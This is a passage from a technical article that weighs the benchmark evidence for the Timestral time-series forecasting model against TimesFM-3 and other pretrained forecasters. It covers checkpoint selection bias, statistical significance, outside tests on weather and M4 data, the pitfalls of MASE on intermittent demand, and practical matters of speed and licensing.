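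Timestral-123M, a second model from the same recipe, also leads TimesFM-3 on all six metrics, by at least 1.2%. A lucky training run could explain one model's lead, but it is a less plausible explanation for both. Training the 5-million-parameter version several times would test this more directly, and should take little compute compared with training the largest one.

### Choosing a model by its public score

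Developers save many checkpoints during training and try many settings. If they score these candidates on a public benchmark and release the best one, its published score will be too good on average, because it was selected partly for doing well on those tasks by chance.

The size of this bias depends on how many candidates there are and how much their scores vary. Among ten equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed scores, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.3%, choosing the best of ten improves the score by almost 0.5%, which is about Timestral's lead over t0-gamma on GIFT-Eval. For the same choice to produce the 1.4% lead over TimesFM-3, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.9%.

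There is no evidence that Mistral chose its checkpoint this way, but *Timestral* doesn't explain how the company chose it. The developers of t0-gamma and TimesFM-3 could have done the same, and if all three did so equally, much of the bias would cancel out.

NX-AI lists Salesforce's GIFT-Eval training collection among the data for its *TiRex-1.1-gifteval* checkpoint. A checkpoint made for one benchmark doesn't prove that the developer selected it by its score, because a developer may need a separate version when one benchmark's permitted training data overlap with another's test data. Mistral's use of one checkpoint for all three benchmarks does make such selection less effective, since a candidate that is lucky on GIFT-Eval may not be lucky on TIME.

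The benchmarks' design makes some selection almost unavoidable. Shchur and colleagues recommend developing models on fev-bench-mini, whose 20 tasks represent the full benchmark later used to rank the finished model. They argue that secret test data would require limits on submissions and would prevent researchers from seeing where their models fail. That is a reasonable trade-off, but it means that a fev-bench score doesn't measure performance on tasks that are new to the model's developers.

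The more models are compared, the more likely it is that some will differ "significantly" by chance. Red Hat Research Quarterly calls GIFT-Eval the field's "de facto leaderboard", and more than a hundred systems have been scored on its 97 tasks. Even ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would differ at the 95% level by chance alone. A confidence interval is only reliable for a pair chosen before seeing the results, but people tend to look at the model that came first. The Nemenyi test corrects for the number of comparisons, but Shchur and colleagues avoid it because it is often too conservative and doesn't show how large a difference is.

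Developers also copy techniques that help on these 97 tasks, even if part of the improvement is specific to those tasks. Progress on TIME has been similarly fast, which suggests that this effect has been small so far.

### Six first places

In its announcement, Mistral emphasizes that Timestral ranks first on all five metrics, and the technical report adds a sixth. If the six results were independent coin flips, a model no better than TimesFM-3 would have a 1 in 64 chance of beating it on all six.

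The six comparisons aren't independent, because each benchmark contributes two metrics based on the same forecasts. MASE measures the error of the point forecast, which for Timestral is the median, and the median is also one of the nine quantiles used in the other metric. If the two metrics on each benchmark always agreed, there would be only three separate comparisons, and Timestral would have a one-in-eight chance of winning all three even if the models were equally good.

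The scores of other models show how often one of two close rivals leads on all six metrics. Mistral's table has 14 models outside the Timestral family with scores on all six. Among them, 17 pairs have GIFT-Eval MASE scores at most 1.4% apart, the gap between Timestral and TimesFM-3. One model leads on all six metrics in 8 of these pairs and on only some of them in the other 9. For example, the largest Toto 2.0 model beats Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval and TIME but has 5% more error on fev-bench under SQL. A lead on all six metrics is therefore common between close rivals but not guaranteed, so Timestral's lead is moderate evidence that it is better than TimesFM-3.

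Sweeps are also normal for a new leader. Jain and Sen reported in August that TimesFM-3 had swept the benchmarks by mean rank, and t0-gamma beat every earlier model in Mistral's table on all six metrics. This pattern makes Timestral's sweep less remarkable, but it also counts against the rankings being mostly noise, because noise would tend to put different models first on different benchmarks.

Combining the margins is more informative than counting first places. TIME and fev-bench share almost no data, so one can treat them as a single set of 198 tasks. Under MASE, Timestral's average lead over TimesFM-3 on this set is 2.4%, which exceeds chance if $s$ is below about 17%. For t0-gamma, the average lead is 2.1% and the limit on $s$ is 15%. If TIME's 98 tasks provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, the limits fall to 14% and 12%.

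The estimates of $s$ for t0-beta ranged from 6% to 16%, and the most relevant was 6%. If MASE behaves like SQL in this respect, luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain Timestral's lead over either rival on these two benchmarks, though its GIFT-Eval lead over t0-gamma is too small to matter much.

Selection could still have inflated Timestral's combined lead of 2.4% over TimesFM-3. But if Mistral picked the best of ten equally good checkpoints, their combined scores would need a standard deviation of about 1.6% for selection to produce the whole lead. That is four times the 0.4% difference between the two Toto models.

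## Tests outside the leaderboards and the choice between the models

If Mistral picked Timestral's checkpoint partly by its public benchmark scores, any resulting advantage would shrink on other data. So far, most tests on such data have compared Timestral or TimesFM-3 with simpler methods, not with each other. These tests can't confirm a lead of 1 to 3%, but they give some idea of when either model is worth using.

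### One summer or three years of Paris weather

Sam Labbe, the developer who blogs as slabb, published a test of Timestral on 20 October, five days after the model's release. Labbe ran three of the four model sizes on series from a known generator, so the pattern to be found was known exactly. He also ran them on recent weather data from Paris, which is probably too new to be in Mistral's training data.

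Labbe compared Timestral with one-line rules, such as repeating yesterday's values. With one summer of weather history, the 209-million-parameter model did worse than that rule. With three years, it beat every rule by about a third, and the 5-million-parameter model matched it. Labbe concluded that the choice of model did not explain the difference in results.

A likely reason is that one summer contains about 90 daily cycles but no complete yearly cycle. Timestral receives no dates, so it cannot account for the approach of autumn. If it forecasts a return to typical summer temperatures while the weather is cooling, repeating yesterday's values will be more accurate. Three years of data, by contrast, contain every season three times.

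This is a very small test. Temperatures and other readings from one city depend on the same weather, so they amount to little more than one dataset. Rearranging the earlier formula for confidence intervals gives the number of independent datasets needed to detect an average difference of $d$ between two models:

$$R > \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

For a difference of 2%, that is about 35 datasets if $s$ is 6% and about 250 if $s$ is 16%. Paris alone therefore can't show that the smallest Timestral is generally as good as the largest. On the leaderboards, the smallest has 4 to 8% more error than the largest.

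The importance of history also shows up in a larger test. For *Foundation or Formula?*, two statisticians at Alexandria University forecast the last 18 months of 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. They repeated the test with shortened histories, which gave these MASE values:

| | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
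| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |

Two more years of history cut TimesFM-3's error by 8%. With full histories, the errors of the three pretrained models differ by less than 1.5%. A user with short records may gain more from finding older data than from switching models.

Input limits could matter when choosing between Timestral and TimesFM-3. Three years of hourly data is 26,280 values. Timestral accepts up to 32,768, but the TimesFM-3 software accepts only 15,360, or about 21 months. A TimesFM-3 user could fit all three years by supplying one value every two hours, but would lose some detail.

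### TimesFM-3 on series with a known formula

The main experiment in *Foundation or Formula?* used 7,200 generated series, which TimesFM-3 can't have memorized. The series came from nine processes, including a seasonal ARIMA process, a sudden shift in level, growth that levels off, and occasional sales separated by many zeros. Each history had 24, 48, 96 or 200 values, and the models forecast the next 12.

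TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length. Automatic ARIMA, in which software chooses the number of terms, had the lowest in 10. The next table shows each method's MASE as a multiple of the lowest in the same combination, so 1.00 means the method was the best.

| | Median combination | Worst combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
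| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 was often only slightly better than automatic ARIMA, but it never failed badly. Other pretrained models did, with worst ratios of 2.18 for TimesFM 2.5, 2.24 for TiRex and 2.75 for Chronos-2. A leaderboard average can hide such failures, so Timestral's lead doesn't show that it would be as dependable as TimesFM-3. The statisticians published their code, so anyone could run Timestral on the same series.

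Part of TimesFM-3's advantage came from series with only two seasonal cycles. The classical software was given the length of the season but almost never fitted a seasonal model to so little data, while the seasonal naive forecast repeated the previous year's values and did well. In a later version of the test with random parameters, all the classical methods had to detect the season themselves. Automatic ARIMA's worst ratio was then 1.58 and TimesFM-3's was 1.55. The seasonal naive forecast, which was the standard of comparison, had become worse and so easier to match, but automatic ARIMA hadn't improved in its worst case.

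Automatic ARIMA had 21 to 24% less error than TimesFM-3 on the seasonal ARIMA process when there were at least four seasonal cycles. TimesFM-3 also did poorly in a follow-up test with a longer horizon. On series that had leveled off near 200, its average forecast fell to 128 by the 48th step. Its MASE was 8.37, against 1.11 for a forecast that repeated past values. TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 also predicted a decline. Comparing a long forecast with the recent level of the series would catch this kind of mistake.

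### When a lower error makes a worse forecast

In one TIME series, TimesFM 2.5 missed the spikes and had a MASE of 0.662. Its average error was 1.12, so the seasonal naive forecast's average error on past data was about 1.7. The TimesFM 2.5 forecast was good by MASE, but it would be useless to an operator who needs warning of the spikes.

Qiao and colleagues found that pretrained models tend to forecast nearly flat lines for series that vary a lot. MASE and CRPS can't show whether a model has captured the structure of such a series or defaulted to a safe middle value. Spikes that look random on a plot of the whole series sometimes turn out to be regular when one zooms in, and a flat line then misses a predictable pattern. If the spikes really are random, a flat line may be the best point forecast available, and the user should look at the upper quantiles instead.

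Shops that sell an item only now and then face a similar problem. In one of the nine generated processes, a sale occurs in 30% of periods and averages five units, so expected demand over 12 periods is 18 units. The median for each period is zero, however, and a shop that stocks the median will have nothing to sell. *Foundation or Formula?* compares several forecasts for this process, with ranges over the four history lengths:

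| | MASE | Bias, in MASE units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always zero | 0.668 to 0.718 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683 to 0.780 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, average of its nine quantiles | 0.915 to 1.002 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Average of past sales | 0.924 to 0.975 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

A forecast of zero sales has the best MASE. TimesFM-3's median comes close, but a shop that followed either forecast would have empty shelves. Averaging the nine quantiles removes almost all of the bias but makes the MASE about 30% worse. That difference is many times Timestral's lead over TimesFM-3, yet a shop planning its total order should still prefer the quantile average. The average of past sales does about as well and requires no model.

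If being one unit short costs nine times as much as having one left over, the shop should stock the 0.9 quantile, which is 6 units per period for this process. Timestral's point forecast is also a median, so its users need to choose the right quantile too.

### A practitioner's case against these models

shako (2026), in *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, makes a broader objection, based on years of forecasting at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe. The essay accepts that the latest models beat statistical baselines on fev-bench, and that the idea behind them is reasonable. Many series do share features such as trends and yearly cycles, and a model could learn these from one field and use them in another.

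But the gains seem small to shako. The best models on fev-bench had about a third less error than seasonal naive, and still lost to naive methods on some series. In language and video, training on huge collections of data revealed a lot of structure. If millions of parameters and millions of series improve forecasts only this much, there probably isn't much more structure to find. Shako also cites DLinear, a model with essentially one linear layer that outperformed transformers on standard long-horizon benchmarks in 2023.

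The essay also argues that benchmarks make these models look better than they are, because people collect and publish series that are fairly well behaved. The models may therefore learn patterns specific to such series and not a general law of how data change over time. TIME's screening, which flags variables that look like pure noise, gives this argument some support.

In shako's experience, a production system needs much more than a few standard models applied to every series, and a pretrained model at best replaces some of the tricks for catching bad forecasts. shako expects general-purpose AI agents to take over by studying each forecasting problem and fitting a model with an explicit structure, such as a trend plus a seasonal pattern.

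Some of the evidence since then supports shako. On 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data ends, automatic ARIMA had a MASE of 0.540 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607. The difference was not statistically significant, and a few series caused much of it, including interest rates whose recent fall TimesFM-3 continued too far. Still, the pretrained model showed no sign of an advantage. On the M4 series, the best entry in the original 2018 competition had a MASE of 0.889, compared with 0.929 for TimesFM-3.

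The strongest reply is that few organizations have an expert for every series. Classical methods won 20 of the 36 combinations in the generated data, but five methods shared those wins. Someone would have to work out which to use for each series, and a wrong choice could double the error or worse. TimesFM-3 came close to the best method in most cases without anyone having to choose. That matters to a company with ten thousand products, even if it doesn't amount to a revolution in forecasting.

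*LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that uses live data, also found that pretrained models consistently outperformed statistical baselines across ten datasets. Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5 had the best average ranks, while Toto 1.0, fourth in TIME's original comparison, did consistently worse. The pretrained models' advantage over statistical baselines therefore seems more stable than their ranking relative to one another.

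How much pretrained models improve on classical methods depends on the data. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), several pretrained models had errors of about 4% on seasonal data when forecasting 12 steps ahead, compared with 14% for ARIMA. A gap that large may mean the ARIMA model handled seasonality badly. For SPY, a fund that follows the American stock market, the best pretrained model had an error of 0.80% one day ahead, compared with 0.79% for a random walk with drift. Over 252 trading days, the errors were 8.3% and 9.7%, respectively.

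The DLinear result provides little evidence about pretraining, because the transformers in that comparison learned from one dataset at a time. The figure of a third from shako refers to point forecasts, whereas under SQL Timestral now has half the error of seasonal naive.

The prediction about agents may be partly right, given how well agentic systems do on the full GIFT-Eval leaderboard. But these systems often use pretrained forecasters as components, so progress on agents could increase demand for models like Timestral.

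### Speed, size, covariates and licenses

| | Timestral-5M | Timestral-209M | TimesFM-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of weights | 20 MB | 837 MB | about 1.3 GB |
| Processor time per forecast | 10 ms | 140 ms | 47 ms |
| Threads used | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| History in the speed test | 2,016 values | 2,016 values | 96 values |
| License for the weights | modified MIT | modified MIT | non-commercial |

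Timestral-209M and TimesFM-3 both run without a graphics processor. Mistral timed Timestral-209M forecasting one day from three weeks of 15-minute data, while the Alexandria statisticians timed TimesFM-3 on a different computer with much shorter histories, so the processor times don't show that TimesFM-3 is faster. On the same short histories, automatic ARIMA took about 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core.

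At the speed Mistral reports, Timestral-209M would take about 23 minutes to forecast 10,000 products, which is fine for a nightly run at most shops. A factory that updates forecasts for 10,000 sensors every 15 minutes would fall behind with one server running at that speed. The 28-million-parameter model is five times faster and would finish in about 5 minutes, so it is the better choice for that factory despite having 2 to 4% more error on the leaderboards.

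Both models accept past-only and known-future covariates. *TimesFM, Generative AI on Microsoft Azure* (Krispin, 2026) confirms this for TimesFM-3. Timestral also accepts categories, such as whether a machine is running, idle or under maintenance. Coding these states as 1, 2 and 3 would imply an order that doesn't exist, so a user of a model that takes only numbers can instead create a separate series of 0s and 1s for each state.

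Covariates can make TimesFM-3 less accurate. When the Alexandria statisticians gave it the month of the year on seasonal data, its error rose in seven of eight cases. Users should therefore test their own covariates, but such tests can easily go wrong. *TimesFM-3 turns the forecast cutoff into an API boundary* (Nakamura, 2026) gives the example of a weather column that records the day each value describes but not when the forecast was issued. A test of last Monday's sales forecast might then use a weather forecast that meteorologists corrected on Tuesday, and the model would look more accurate than it could have been on Monday. Storing the issue time with each value prevents this.

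For businesses, the license may matter more than accuracy in choosing between the models. Google's license for the TimesFM-3 weights allows use "solely for your Non-Commercial Purposes", so a company needs a separate agreement to use them in production. The TimesFM code and the TimesFM 2.5 weights are under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use.

Le Fil IA reports that Timestral's weights have a modified MIT license, which is more permissive than Google's but less so than Apache 2.0. The standard MIT license allows commercial use, but a modified version can add conditions, so a company should read Mistral's terms before building a product on the model.

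If those terms allow its intended use, the company's alternatives include Chronos-2, Toto 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5, all under Apache 2.0. Timestral's error on GIFT-Eval, measured by MASE, is 5 to 7% lower than theirs, a much larger lead than it has over TimesFM-3. Its lead over t0-gamma is even smaller than its lead over TimesFM-3, so t0-gamma's license is worth checking too.
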